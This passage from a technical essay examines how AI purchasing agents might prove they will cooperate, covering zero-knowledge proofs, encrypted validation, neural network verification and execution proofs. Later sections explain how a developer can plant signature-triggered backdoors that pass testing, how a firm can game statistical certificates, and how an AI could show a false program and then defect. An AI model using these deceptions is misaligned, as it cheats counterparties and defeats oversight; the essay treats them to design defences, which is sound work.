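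Proofs of this kind can stay short and quick to check even when the computation is long. Cryptographers call them SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Argument" means soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means the prover must actually have a witness.

### A price that binds without being seen

The poet Goethe once wanted to learn what a publisher would pay for one of his works. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski use this story to explain why a seller might want to commit to a secret rule without trusting anyone else with it.

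In their simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price. Suppose the sales agent's price is 60 and, to keep the numbers small, prices are multiples of 10 up to 70. Counted in tens, the price is 6, or 110 in binary. The agents share two random numbers, g and h, from a large set in which discrete logarithms are hard to find.

1. For each bit of the price, the sales agent picks a random exponent r. It publishes gʳ if the bit is 0 and hʳ if the bit is 1.
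2. The purchasing agent states the most it will pay.
3. If this is at least the price, the sales agent reveals the bits and their exponents, and the purchasing agent pays 60.
4. Otherwise, the sales agent proves that its price is higher, and there is no sale.

The three published numbers are a cryptographic commitment to the price. They hide it because gʳ and hʳ are equally likely to be any number in the set when r is random. They also bind the sales agent, which means it can open each bit in only one way. Every published number is a power of both g and h, but the agent can't feasibly know both exponents, because it could then calculate the discrete logarithm of h to base g, which is infeasible. The agent must give proofs of knowledge because a suitable exponent exists for either bit, so proving only that one exists would be worthless.

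Suppose the purchasing agent will pay at most 40. The sales agent has to prove that its price is at least 50, encoded as 101. A three-bit number is at least 101 exactly when its first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The sales agent uses the method from the previous example to prove that it knows the exponent to base h for the first number and for at least one of the other two. The purchasing agent learns only that the price is 50, 60 or 70.

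If the purchasing agent would pay 70, it can safely state this, because the sales agent can no longer raise its price from 60. But the sales agent learns the purchasing agent's limit and could use it in later deals.

A proof about a hidden rule may also need to cover how the rule treats every possible buyer. In another example from *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, a buyer can pay a hidden price a for a 50% chance of getting an item, and a further hidden price b to make the chance 100%. The buyer reports its value v for the item. It gets nothing if v/2 is below a, a 50% chance if v/2 is at least a but below b, and the item for certain otherwise. If a is 30 and b is 20, a buyer with a value of 55 gets nothing by telling the truth, but by claiming 60 it gets the item for 50 and gains 5. Truthful reporting is best for every buyer exactly when a ≤ b. The seller can prove this inequality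 before the buyer reports anything.

The general construction works for any rule that a program can express. The seller commits to the program and proves that it has the required property, using a hidden formal proof in a language such as Lean. After the buyers report, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the hidden program produced it. The work in the commitment step is roughly proportional to the combined length of the program and the formal proof, and the work in the outcome step grows roughly with the program's running time. If the seller breaks its rule, the checks fail publicly with high probability, but somebody still has to impose a penalty.

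For the purchasing agent, the hidden rule would be its decision procedure, and the required property would be K, the statement that the program plays C whenever its opponent presents a valid K-certificate. Its commitment should include a random number as well as the code. Otherwise, a sales agent that knew everything about the program except a price limit between 0 and 127 could hash all 128 versions and find the one that matched.

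### Property proofs and execution proofs

The proof that accompanies the commitment and the proof that accompanies the outcome cover different things, even when both rely on the same cryptography.

| | Property proof | Execution proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret witness** | The program and a formal proof about it | The program and any private data it used |
| **Computation behind the proof** | A proof checker accepts the formal proof | The program runs once |
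| **What the verifier learns** | The program meets the specification on every input it covers | This output came from this program and this input |
| **When the prover needs a new one** | After every change to the program | After every run |
| **Can it establish K?** | Yes | No |

K covers every valid certificate an opponent might present, so a single run cannot establish it. Even a program that always defects could supply a valid execution proof for each defection.

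To establish K, the purchasing firm gives the proof system its program, the random number from the commitment and a formal proof. The proof system then shows that three steps succeeded:

1. The program and the random number produce the published commitment.
2. Inserting the program into the text of K produces the statement to be proved.
3. The proof checker accepts the formal proof of that statement.

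The second step must happen inside the hidden computation. If the firm could supply the statement itself, it could prove K for a harmless program and attach the commitment to a different one.

Systems for proving logical statements in zero knowledge differ in how much they hide. ZKUNSAT, which Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, presented, lets a prover show that no assignment of true and false can satisfy a formula. This can establish that a program is safe if the formula describes a violation. For the four-line program that satisfies K, let V mean that the opponent's evidence is valid and P that the program plays C. A violation would have to satisfy three conditions together:

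- not V, or P (this is how the program works)
- V
- not P

Resolution combines two conditions by cancelling a statement against its negation. The first two conditions give P, and P contradicts the third, so no violation is possible. If the program had a hidden override for one-off orders, the first condition would be "not V, or one-off, or P". A one-off order would then satisfy all three conditions, so no proof of safety would exist.

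ZKUNSAT checks the resolution steps without revealing them. But *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes ZKUNSAT as a method for public formulas, and a formula that encodes the purchasing agent's program could reveal most of the program's logic. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* therefore has the prover show first that its hidden program translates into a hidden formula, and then that this formula entails the specification. *ZKSMT* also hides the formula and its proof, and it covers a richer logic that can include theories such as arithmetic.

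### What it costs to check a hidden proof

Two projects have put Lean's proof checking inside a zero-knowledge proof. The earlier one, zkPi from Stanford, uses a hand-built set of equations for part of Lean's logic. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, macroLean, that instead runs an existing checker for all of Lean inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly. A proof that the checker ran correctly and accepted a theorem's proof then serves as a proof that the theorem is true. The paper tests macroLean on three very simple theorems.

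| Theorem | Ordinary check in Lean | Producing a proof without zero knowledge | Producing a zero-knowledge proof | Checking the zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 909 s | 0.29 s |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 1,144 s | 0.27 s |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 957 s | 0.28 s |

Each zero-knowledge proof took 15 to 19 minutes to produce and was about 4 kilobytes long. Most of that time went into a final step that always has 27.6 million equations, so larger theorems would not lengthen it. The earlier steps take longer for larger theorems, roughly two seconds per kilobyte of Lean proof in these tests. If that rate held, a 10-megabyte proof would take about five and a half hours. That would be tolerable for a program that rarely changes, but the tests covered only three tiny theorems, which are weak evidence of how long proofs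 thousands of times larger would take.

Wang and colleagues also wrote their own checker for a much smaller logic. It produced zero-knowledge proofs of the same theorems in 3 to 67 seconds, but it couldn't handle ordinary Lean proofs and failed on the irrationality of √2. For all of these theorems, running Lean directly was faster than checking the cryptographic proof, so the only reason to use a cryptographic proof was secrecy.

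macroLean would need changes before it could certify K. It hides the formal proof but identifies the theorem publicly, and the theorem here would contain the purchasing agent's code. It also publishes a hash of the input, which the firm would have to protect with a random number.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* avoids the need for a general proof checker by handling only systems that move between states. The prover publishes a ranking function, which gives each state a limit on how many more times an undesirable event can happen. If this limit never rises, and it falls each time the event happens, the event cannot keep happening forever. The cryptographic proof shows that the hidden system obeys these rules.

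One version of the method lists every state. Another uses rules of the form "if these linear inequalities hold, update the variables in this way", and the amount of computation it needs depends on the number of logical conditions to prove, not on the number of states. The table shows how long each version took to produce a proof, excluding preparation.

| Hidden system | States | Listing every state | Working with rules |
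|---|---|---|---|
| Connection handshake | About 780 | 6 s | 1 min |
| Network address request | About 2 million | Not feasible within two hours | 25 min |
| Scheduler for five processes | About 1,200 | 12 s | Ran out of memory |

The scheduler has few states but produced more than 38,000 conditions. A purchasing agent's payment routine could have a simple enough structure for the rule-based version, with K written as "whenever the check accepts, the program later plays C". The model would then take the check's outcome as an input, so the firm would still need evidence that its real program performs the check correctly.

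Hiding the witness also makes forgeries harder to notice. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the code behind the proof and used them to produce a proof that passed verification, claiming an even faster algorithm that it didn't have. Readers may spot the mistake in a false proof published openly, but a verifier that sees only a hidden proof's result has nothing else to examine. The program that defines what the proof covers therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as an ordinary proof checker.

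### When an execution proof is enough

An execution proof can replace a property proof if the parties care about only one deal and already know which rule should apply, and if nothing irreversible happens before the proof arrives. Escrow can satisfy the last condition by holding the money until then.

Suppose the supplier has agreed to charge the cost of materials and labour plus 10%, but wants to keep the two costs private. It commits to figures of 40 for materials and 20 for labour, and the purchasing firm places 70 in escrow. The supplier then proves that the agreed rule, applied to the hidden figures, gives a price of 66. The escrow service pays the supplier 66 on delivery and returns 4. The purchasing firm can work out that the costs add up to 60, but not how much was for materials and how much for labour.

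The proof cannot show that the supplier really spent these amounts. For that, the hidden input would have to include evidence such as invoices signed by the supplier's own suppliers.

A rule that uses random numbers gives a firm another way to cheat. If a program pays in full 95% of the time, a firm that runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one run that withholds payment. The firm could then submit an execution proof for that run alone. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, the random input comes from outside the seller's control, or the two sides generate it together. For example, the firm commits to one random number, the supplier replies with another, and the program combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

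None of this helps two agents that must move simultaneously and cannot undo their moves. The sales agent would receive the execution proof only after it had shipped the goods. It needs to know beforehand how the purchasing agent's program will respond, which requires a property proof. If an escrow service can cancel every deal in which one side defects, the agents don't need K, because neither can be cheated.

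### Questions to an encrypted program

The sales agent could also examine the purchasing agent's code in encrypted form. Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to run a computation on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result, without decrypting anything along the way. The two agents could use it as follows:

1. The purchasing agent encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to the sales agent.
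2. The sales agent runs a program called the validator on the encrypted code. The validator tests whether the code has some property, outputs 1 or 0, and signs the answer with the sales agent's secret signing key.
3. The sales agent sends the result back. It cannot read the result, because the answer and signature are still encrypted.
4. The purchasing agent decrypts the result and makes sure that it contains only one bit and a signature. It then returns both.
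5. The sales agent checks the signature. The purchasing agent cannot forge it, so the answer must have come from the validator.

The signed message should include a new session number for each exchange. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could get a harmless program approved and then reuse the signed 1 for a worse program. The encryption also has to hide which computation the sales agent performed, because the validator contains the sales agent's signing key.

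This protocol can reveal more than a single bit because the signature can carry extra information. If the purchasing agent checked only the length of a common 512-bit signature, the validator could replace the signature with 512 bits of source code. The purchasing agent can prevent this by verifying the signature before returning it, but many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message. The validator could choose one whose last seven bits encode the purchasing agent's price limit, and the purchasing agent would not detect this. The agents therefore need a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature.

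Even then, the purchasing agent controls only the format of the answer. It doesn't know which question the validator answered. Instead of testing whether the code cooperates, the sales agent could find out whether the price limit is above 63. If the limit is a whole number from 0 to 127, seven such questions are enough to determine it:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 63? | Yes | 64–127 |
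| Above 95? | No | 64–95 |
| Above 79? | Yes | 80–95 |
| Above 87? | Yes | 88–95 |
| Above 91? | No | 88–91 |
| Above 89? | Yes | 90–91 |
| Above 90? | No | 90 |

Limiting each supplier to one question would not prevent this, because seven suppliers could share their answers. At one bit per question, copying a one-megabyte program would take about eight million questions, but the most valuable secrets in it may be very short. Refusing to answer doesn't help much either, since a supplier will probably read silence as a 0.

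The purchasing agent could insist on a public validator and require proof that the sales agent ran it. But if the question is public, the purchasing agent can answer it with a property proof without sending its code, even encrypted. That is safer in the long run, because the sales agent could keep an encrypted program indefinitely and read all of it if it ever obtained the key or broke the encryption. The commitments in the hidden-price example contain no information about the price, so more computing power would not reveal it. However, a quantum computer that could find discrete logarithms would let the seller change the price after committing to it.

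The homomorphic protocol does have the advantage of letting the sales agent keep its test secret. A supplier might want to run trial orders that the purchasing agent's developer could not prepare for. But computing with fully homomorphic encryption is still orders of magnitude slower than working with unencrypted data. The validator also has to run for a fixed number of steps, because the sales agent cannot see when an encrypted computation has finished.

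### What leaks anyway

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the claim being proved, so how much the prover reveals depends on the claim. K reveals only how a program treats holders of valid K-certificates. A certificate that a program never pays more than 90 reveals an upper limit on its price, and one that specifies its output for every order reveals its entire behaviour. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* warns that if the public specification or the ranking function fits only one possible system, a verifier could in principle reconstruct that system, however good the cryptography. In a less extreme case, a ranking function that counts down the days until payment might show suppliers that the purchasing agent always waits until the last day. Choosing specifications and ranking functions that avoid such leaks is an open problem.

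Claims that are harmless separately can also reveal too much together. If one certificate shows that the price limit is at least 88 and another shows that it is at most 91, a supplier that sees both has narrowed it to four values. The firm has to consider everything it has already certified before it issues another certificate.

A certificate also shows that the firm was able and willing to produce one, and if the proof is non-interactive, anyone who receives it can show it to others as evidence of this. If the firm uses the same commitment with every supplier, the suppliers can tell that they are dealing with the same program. The firm can prevent this by using a new random number to make a new commitment, but it then has to produce another proof. The time it takes to generate a certificate may also depend on the hidden program, so the firm should not respond to each request as soon as the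 computation finishes.

No proof system can hide what others later see an agent do. A purchasing agent that accepts an offer of 85 and rejects one of 95 reveals that its limit probably lies between them. A price can also reveal a supplier's costs. Suppose a supplier believes that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and sets the price that maximises its expected profit. With a unit cost of c, that price is (100 + c)/2. A buyer that knows how the supplier set its price and pays 80 can calculate that the cost is 60, although the supplier has proved nothing about its costs.

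## Certifying agents that are neural networks

A reader can follow every path through the four-line program for K, and the program has only two possible outputs. An agent built on a language model has neither advantage. A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions that use the model's weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The agent picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until its reply is complete. No line of the program contains the rule for paying a supplier, because the decision depends on all the weights and the entire text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

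### Defining cooperation over text

K requires the program to play C, which is one of two moves in a payoff table. In a conversation, the purchasing agent might answer an invoice with "We'll settle this as soon as our review is complete." This could be an honest step towards payment or the start of an indefinite delay. A formal proof needs a definition that sorts every possible reply into C or D, and ordinary language doesn't provide one.

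The firm could define cooperation by the agent's actions instead of its words. The agent would end every deal with a call to a payment tool, and C would mean a call that releases the full price within five days. This definition is exact, but the agent could still cheat earlier in the conversation by inventing defects to talk the supplier into a lower price, then paying that price in full. Alternatively, a second language model could judge whether each reply is cooperative. The firm would then have to prove properties of both networks, and an agent that found wording to fool the judge could cheat while satisfying the specification.

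The other half of K is easier to define, because a valid K-certificate is a piece of data. Ordinary code can run `check` and insert the result into the network's input. The firm would then have to prove that the network pays whenever the result is "accepted", whatever else the input contains. The input also includes the firm's own instructions, and the same weights may cooperate under one set of instructions and cheat under another. The fingerprint must therefore cover the instructions too, unless the proof holds for all of them. Most agents also sample their tokens at random, so the specification needs a threshold, such as "plays C with probability at least 0.99", unless the agent always picks the most likely token.

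Researchers have tried to define formal properties over text for simpler tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called safeNLP. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one about medical questions, and generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then computed the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label. The two best tools proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

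A box only approximates the set of sentences that share a meaning. If each sentence were represented by just two numbers, two paraphrases might be at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.1). The smallest box containing both runs from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second. It includes the point (0.4, 0.5), which may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there could be harmless. A third paraphrase at (0.5, 0.3) would be outside the box, and the proof wouldn't cover it. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

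### Bounding the output of a small network

Once a property has a formal definition, a tool can try to prove it by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a tiny network with two inputs, an inspection score x₁ and a delivery delay x₂, and pays in full if the output y is above 0.35. The firm wants to prove that it pays on every order with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. The network has two neurons, each of which applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged:

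- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The tool takes the lowest and highest value of each expression in turn.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 2 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2 | 0.8 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ | 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The output is guaranteed to lie between 0.3 and 2 for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. This doesn't yet prove that the agent always pays, because 0.3 is below 0.35. But the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1, and no order has both scores.

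The tool can get a tighter bound by splitting the range. For x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9, h₁ is at least 1.1 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so y is at least 0.4. For x₁ between 0.9 and 1, h₁ is at least 1.3 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so y is at least 0.5. Both results are above 0.35, which completes the proof. The leading tools combine this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, with a more precise method that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs.

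### The worst case

Splitting can take a very long time. A ReLU neuron whose input may be positive or negative gives two cases, so 100 such neurons can give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and finding one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

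The proof translates logical formulas into networks. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). This neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails, which happens only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron for each condition in a long formula, and further neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes every condition's neuron output 0. A tool that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any formula of this kind.

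This matters for certificates because a violation and a guarantee need different evidence. The input that causes a violation is itself a short certificate, since anyone can run the network on it and check. A guarantee has to cover every input, and unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some networks satisfy a property that has no short proof. An honest firm with such a network couldn't send a usable certificate of that property.

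Worst-case results don't determine how hard ordinary networks are to verify. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools gave the right answer for all of them.

### The reach of current verification tools

The competition ran in July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

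| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
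| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | The label is correct throughout a box | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety conditions for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The condition holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its properties concern small changes to a particular image. Some cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). K is more like the properties in the last row, because it must hold for every input that contains an accepted certificate, but the networks in that row have only two to six inputs.

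The design of language models is also harder to verify than VGG-16's. They are transformers, which repeatedly multiply computed values by one another, while the simplest networks multiply computed values only by fixed weights. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of the transformer problems made verification feasible by keeping only two or three layers and replacing one standard component with another. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That might be a real advance, but the designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose a faulty tool. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

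Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, much as the author of a packet filter can write code that is easy to prove safe, but this training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on one such network that labels 84% of test images correctly and provably still labels 66% correctly under small changes to the pixels. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

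A verification tool's answer is not yet a certificate that a distrustful supplier could check, and the tools contain bugs. NeuralSAT had 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, solved 3,108 problems and came second. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require proofs, which a supplier could check without trusting the tool or its developers.

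Rounding causes another gap. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every step. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. A certificate for a network would have to specify which arithmetic it covers, and the firm would have to run the agent with that arithmetic.

Some recent work applies verification to complete language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. Its method estimates the possible error and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of cases at one size of change, but some of its results were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and no errors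 appeared in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Choosing a factor because it removed the known errors gives less assurance than a proof. K also covers much more than the next token near one input, since it applies to whole replies to any text that contains an accepted certificate.

### Proofs that a model ran

Cryptographers have made more progress with execution proofs, which show that a particular output came from running a hidden model. A 2024 system, zkLLM, can produce these proofs for a language model with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

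*NanoZK* (2026) divides the model into parts and proves each one separately. GPT-2 has twelve blocks, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token by itself. Each part's proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes, so all 24 would total 77 to 89 kilobytes. Proving an MLP took about 6.3 seconds at every width tested, up to GPT-2's, because the system always reserves the same number of equations and leaves some unused for smaller models. The twelve MLPs would take about 76 seconds if proved one after another. Attention takes longer to prove as models get wider, which limits how far the method scales. An older tool, EZKL, proves the whole model at once. Its proof exceeded 14 megabytes for a model two thirds as wide as GPT-2, and it ran out of memory on wider models.

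The new protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is much faster. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The verifier recalculates them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes the weights along the path, so a firm that wanted to keep its weights secret would reveal some of them with every proof. Checking one path can also miss a change elsewhere in the network.

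These proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the prover has to convert the model's weights and intermediate values. With three decimal places, for example, 0.12345 becomes 123 thousandths. This rounding can change a decision. If the original model gives "pay" a score of 2.0004 and "withhold" a score of 2.0003, both become 2.000, and the order in which the software lists them may decide the outcome. The proof covers only the rounded model, which is a slightly different program, so the firm should use that model for its actual decisions too. Whole-number arithmetic also has the advantage of giving the same result on every machine.

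None of these systems shows that a model is cooperative, because an execution proof would be just as valid for a model that withholds payment from an honest supplier.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A developer might also make an agent behave well on almost every input so that it looks trustworthy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor, a change in behaviour that only a secret kind of input triggers.

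The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. Suppose the purchasing firm gives each order a long reference number. The agent's developer adds a component that checks whether this number is a valid signature on the rest of the order, and reverses the payment decision if it is. The firm has the secret signing key, so it can put a signature on the orders it wants to cheat on and a random number on the others. Millions of tests would find nothing, because a supplier that could find a triggering order by testing the agent could also forge signatures, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. But someone who can read the whole model might recognise the extra component.

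The second construction applies to certain training methods that build a model on randomly chosen features. The developer uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even with access to all the weights and training data. The theorem covers only these methods, so it doesn't establish that developers can do the same with the methods used to train large language models.

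A proof of correct training wouldn't necessarily exclude such a backdoor, because a developer that follows the second construction does use the agreed method and data and could truthfully prove both. To exclude the backdoor, the random numbers would also have to come from a source that the developer can't influence, like those in the randomised pricing rules described earlier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, although it estimates the computing resources needed by adding up measurements of separate operations.

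A proof that a property holds for every input would rule out both kinds of backdoor. If the agent withholds payment on an order with a signed reference number, the statement "pays in full on every order with an accepted certificate" is false, so a sound proof system can't prove it. The verifier doesn't need to find the trigger or suspect that one exists.

However, undetectability also limits how anyone could produce such proofs. A fast, sound tool that could prove the property for honest models from their weights alone would always fail on backdoored ones, so it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. For models of this type, any fast, sound tool must therefore fail on nearly all honest models too, unless their developer can add information from training that the weights don't reveal.

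Researchers have since studied defences that don't require finding the backdoor. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to neutralise some backdoors by never giving the model the suspicious input. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, in arithmetic modulo 101, and the input 20 might be a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 57, and gives the model two inputs, 57 and 20 + 57 = 77. The correct answers are 70 and 29. Subtracting 70 from 29 gives −41, which is 60 modulo 101, the right answer for 20. Each input on its own is a random number, so it is unlikely to be a trigger. This works only for functions with a suitable mathematical structure, and a decision based on a conversation has no obvious structure of this kind. Also in 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied defenders that only have to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They showed that this is feasible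 for functions that are easy to learn from examples but, again under cryptographic assumptions, not for efficient programs in general.

### Statistical certificates

If the firm can't fully prove the property, it could certify how often its agent cooperates, using random trial orders like those described earlier. If the agent pays in full on all 3,000 orders drawn from an agreed distribution, the supplier can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent cheats on less than 0.1% of orders from that distribution.

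Execution proofs can show that the committed model gave all 3,000 answers. To prevent the firm from preparing for the test, the two sides should choose the orders at random after the firm has committed to a model. At zkLLM's speed for Llama-2-7B, the proofs would take about 13.5 days if each order needed one inference. That may be acceptable for a model that handles many thousands of deals, but most agents make many inferences per decision, so their proofs would take longer.

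Some tools in Ladner and colleagues' competition use a related method, conformal prediction, for networks that are too large to verify exactly. If a tool measures some error on 999 random inputs, the error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This method requires no knowledge of how the network works, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to inputs from that distribution.

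For K, a statistical certificate replaces "whenever the opponent presents a valid K-certificate" with "in at least 99.9% of cases like those in the test". This weaker guarantee is nearly as good if real orders come from the same distribution as the test cases. With the payoffs used so far, a supplier that cooperates with such an agent earns 1.997 per deal on average instead of 2. But the purchasing firm chooses which orders to place, so if it knows which 0.1% of possible orders its agent will cheat on, it can place only those. A firm whose agent has a signature backdoor could pass any number of random tests and then cheat on any order it chose.

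### Proofs from understanding the network

Another approach uses mechanistic interpretability, which explains how a network reaches its answers, to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this approach to small transformers that have to return the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation into a program that reads the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

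One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. For a network that outputs the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose researchers find that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could then check separately that larger numbers receive more attention than smaller ones and that the copying works. Comparing attention for every pair of numbers takes only 64², or 4,096, steps. The real calculation is more complicated, but it saves steps in the same way. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* found that better explanations of a network led to shorter proofs and that more faithful ones led to tighter bounds on its accuracy.

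The main obstacle is the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift the network's output by up to 0.2 in either direction. In practice, many of these shifts would cancel out, but a proof has to allow for a total shift of 2, which can make the bound useless. The networks in the experiments had a single attention layer and no MLPs, so they were far simpler than GPT-2. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method, but nobody has the explanation needed for a proof about how a language model behaves in a negotiation.

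For K, a proof of this kind would be stronger than a test because it leaves no sampling error. If it established 100% accuracy over every relevant input, it would be a property proof of K. If it established only that accuracy was at least 97%, it would have the same weakness as a statistical certificate, since the firm could choose its orders from the remaining 3%.

### Letting a small program make the move

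The firm can avoid proving anything about the network if a short program makes the decision that K covers. The language model could write this program itself, along with a formal proof that a checker then confirms. The purchasing agent might work like this:

```
def act(order, key, fingerprint, evidence):
    if check(key, fingerprint, evidence):
        return "C"
    return network_decides(order)
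```

If `check` accepts, the program returns C before the network can affect the result. K places no requirement on other cases, so the network can choose any action in them. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, its training or its response to unusual text. Even a backdoor in the network couldn't make the program violate K, as long as the network can't change `act` or make payments by another route. The stricter specification K\*, which requires D whenever the check fails, would need a different last line and would leave the network nothing to decide.

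This is the only approach here that could provide K itself with present methods. Its drawback is that the agent can't use judgement in the certified cases. If a supplier with a valid certificate sends an invoice for goods that never arrived, `act` still returns C. The developers could add an exception for undelivered goods, but the program would no longer satisfy K, and they would need a new specification with a formal definition of delivery. Every exception also gives the firm another way to cheat, such as not recording deliveries.

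The network can also influence what the program does when it plays C. If the network reads the supplier's email and fills in the price, it could enter 60 when the parties agreed on 70, and the program would pay 60. The price, delivery date and supplier's account should therefore come from an order record that both firms have signed. The language model can still search for suppliers, negotiate and draft the order, because none of this can change the move once both firms have signed.

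Since every new program needs its own certificate, the model should write one general program and reuse it. The model must also be unable to bypass the program after certification. A language model that has written `act` and promised to follow it may still do something else when the invoice arrives, so the payment system has to take its instructions from `act`, not from the model.

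## Tying the certificate to the agent that acts

A K-certificate proves that the program with a certain fingerprint cooperates with every holder of a valid K-certificate, but not that the payment system takes its instructions from that program. Nisan Stiennon raised this problem in a comment on the forum essay *Proof of Collusion*. Suppose an AI writes DUPOC, the program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. The AI shows DUPOC to another agent and claims it as its own source code. The other agent checks the program and cooperates, but the AI defects.

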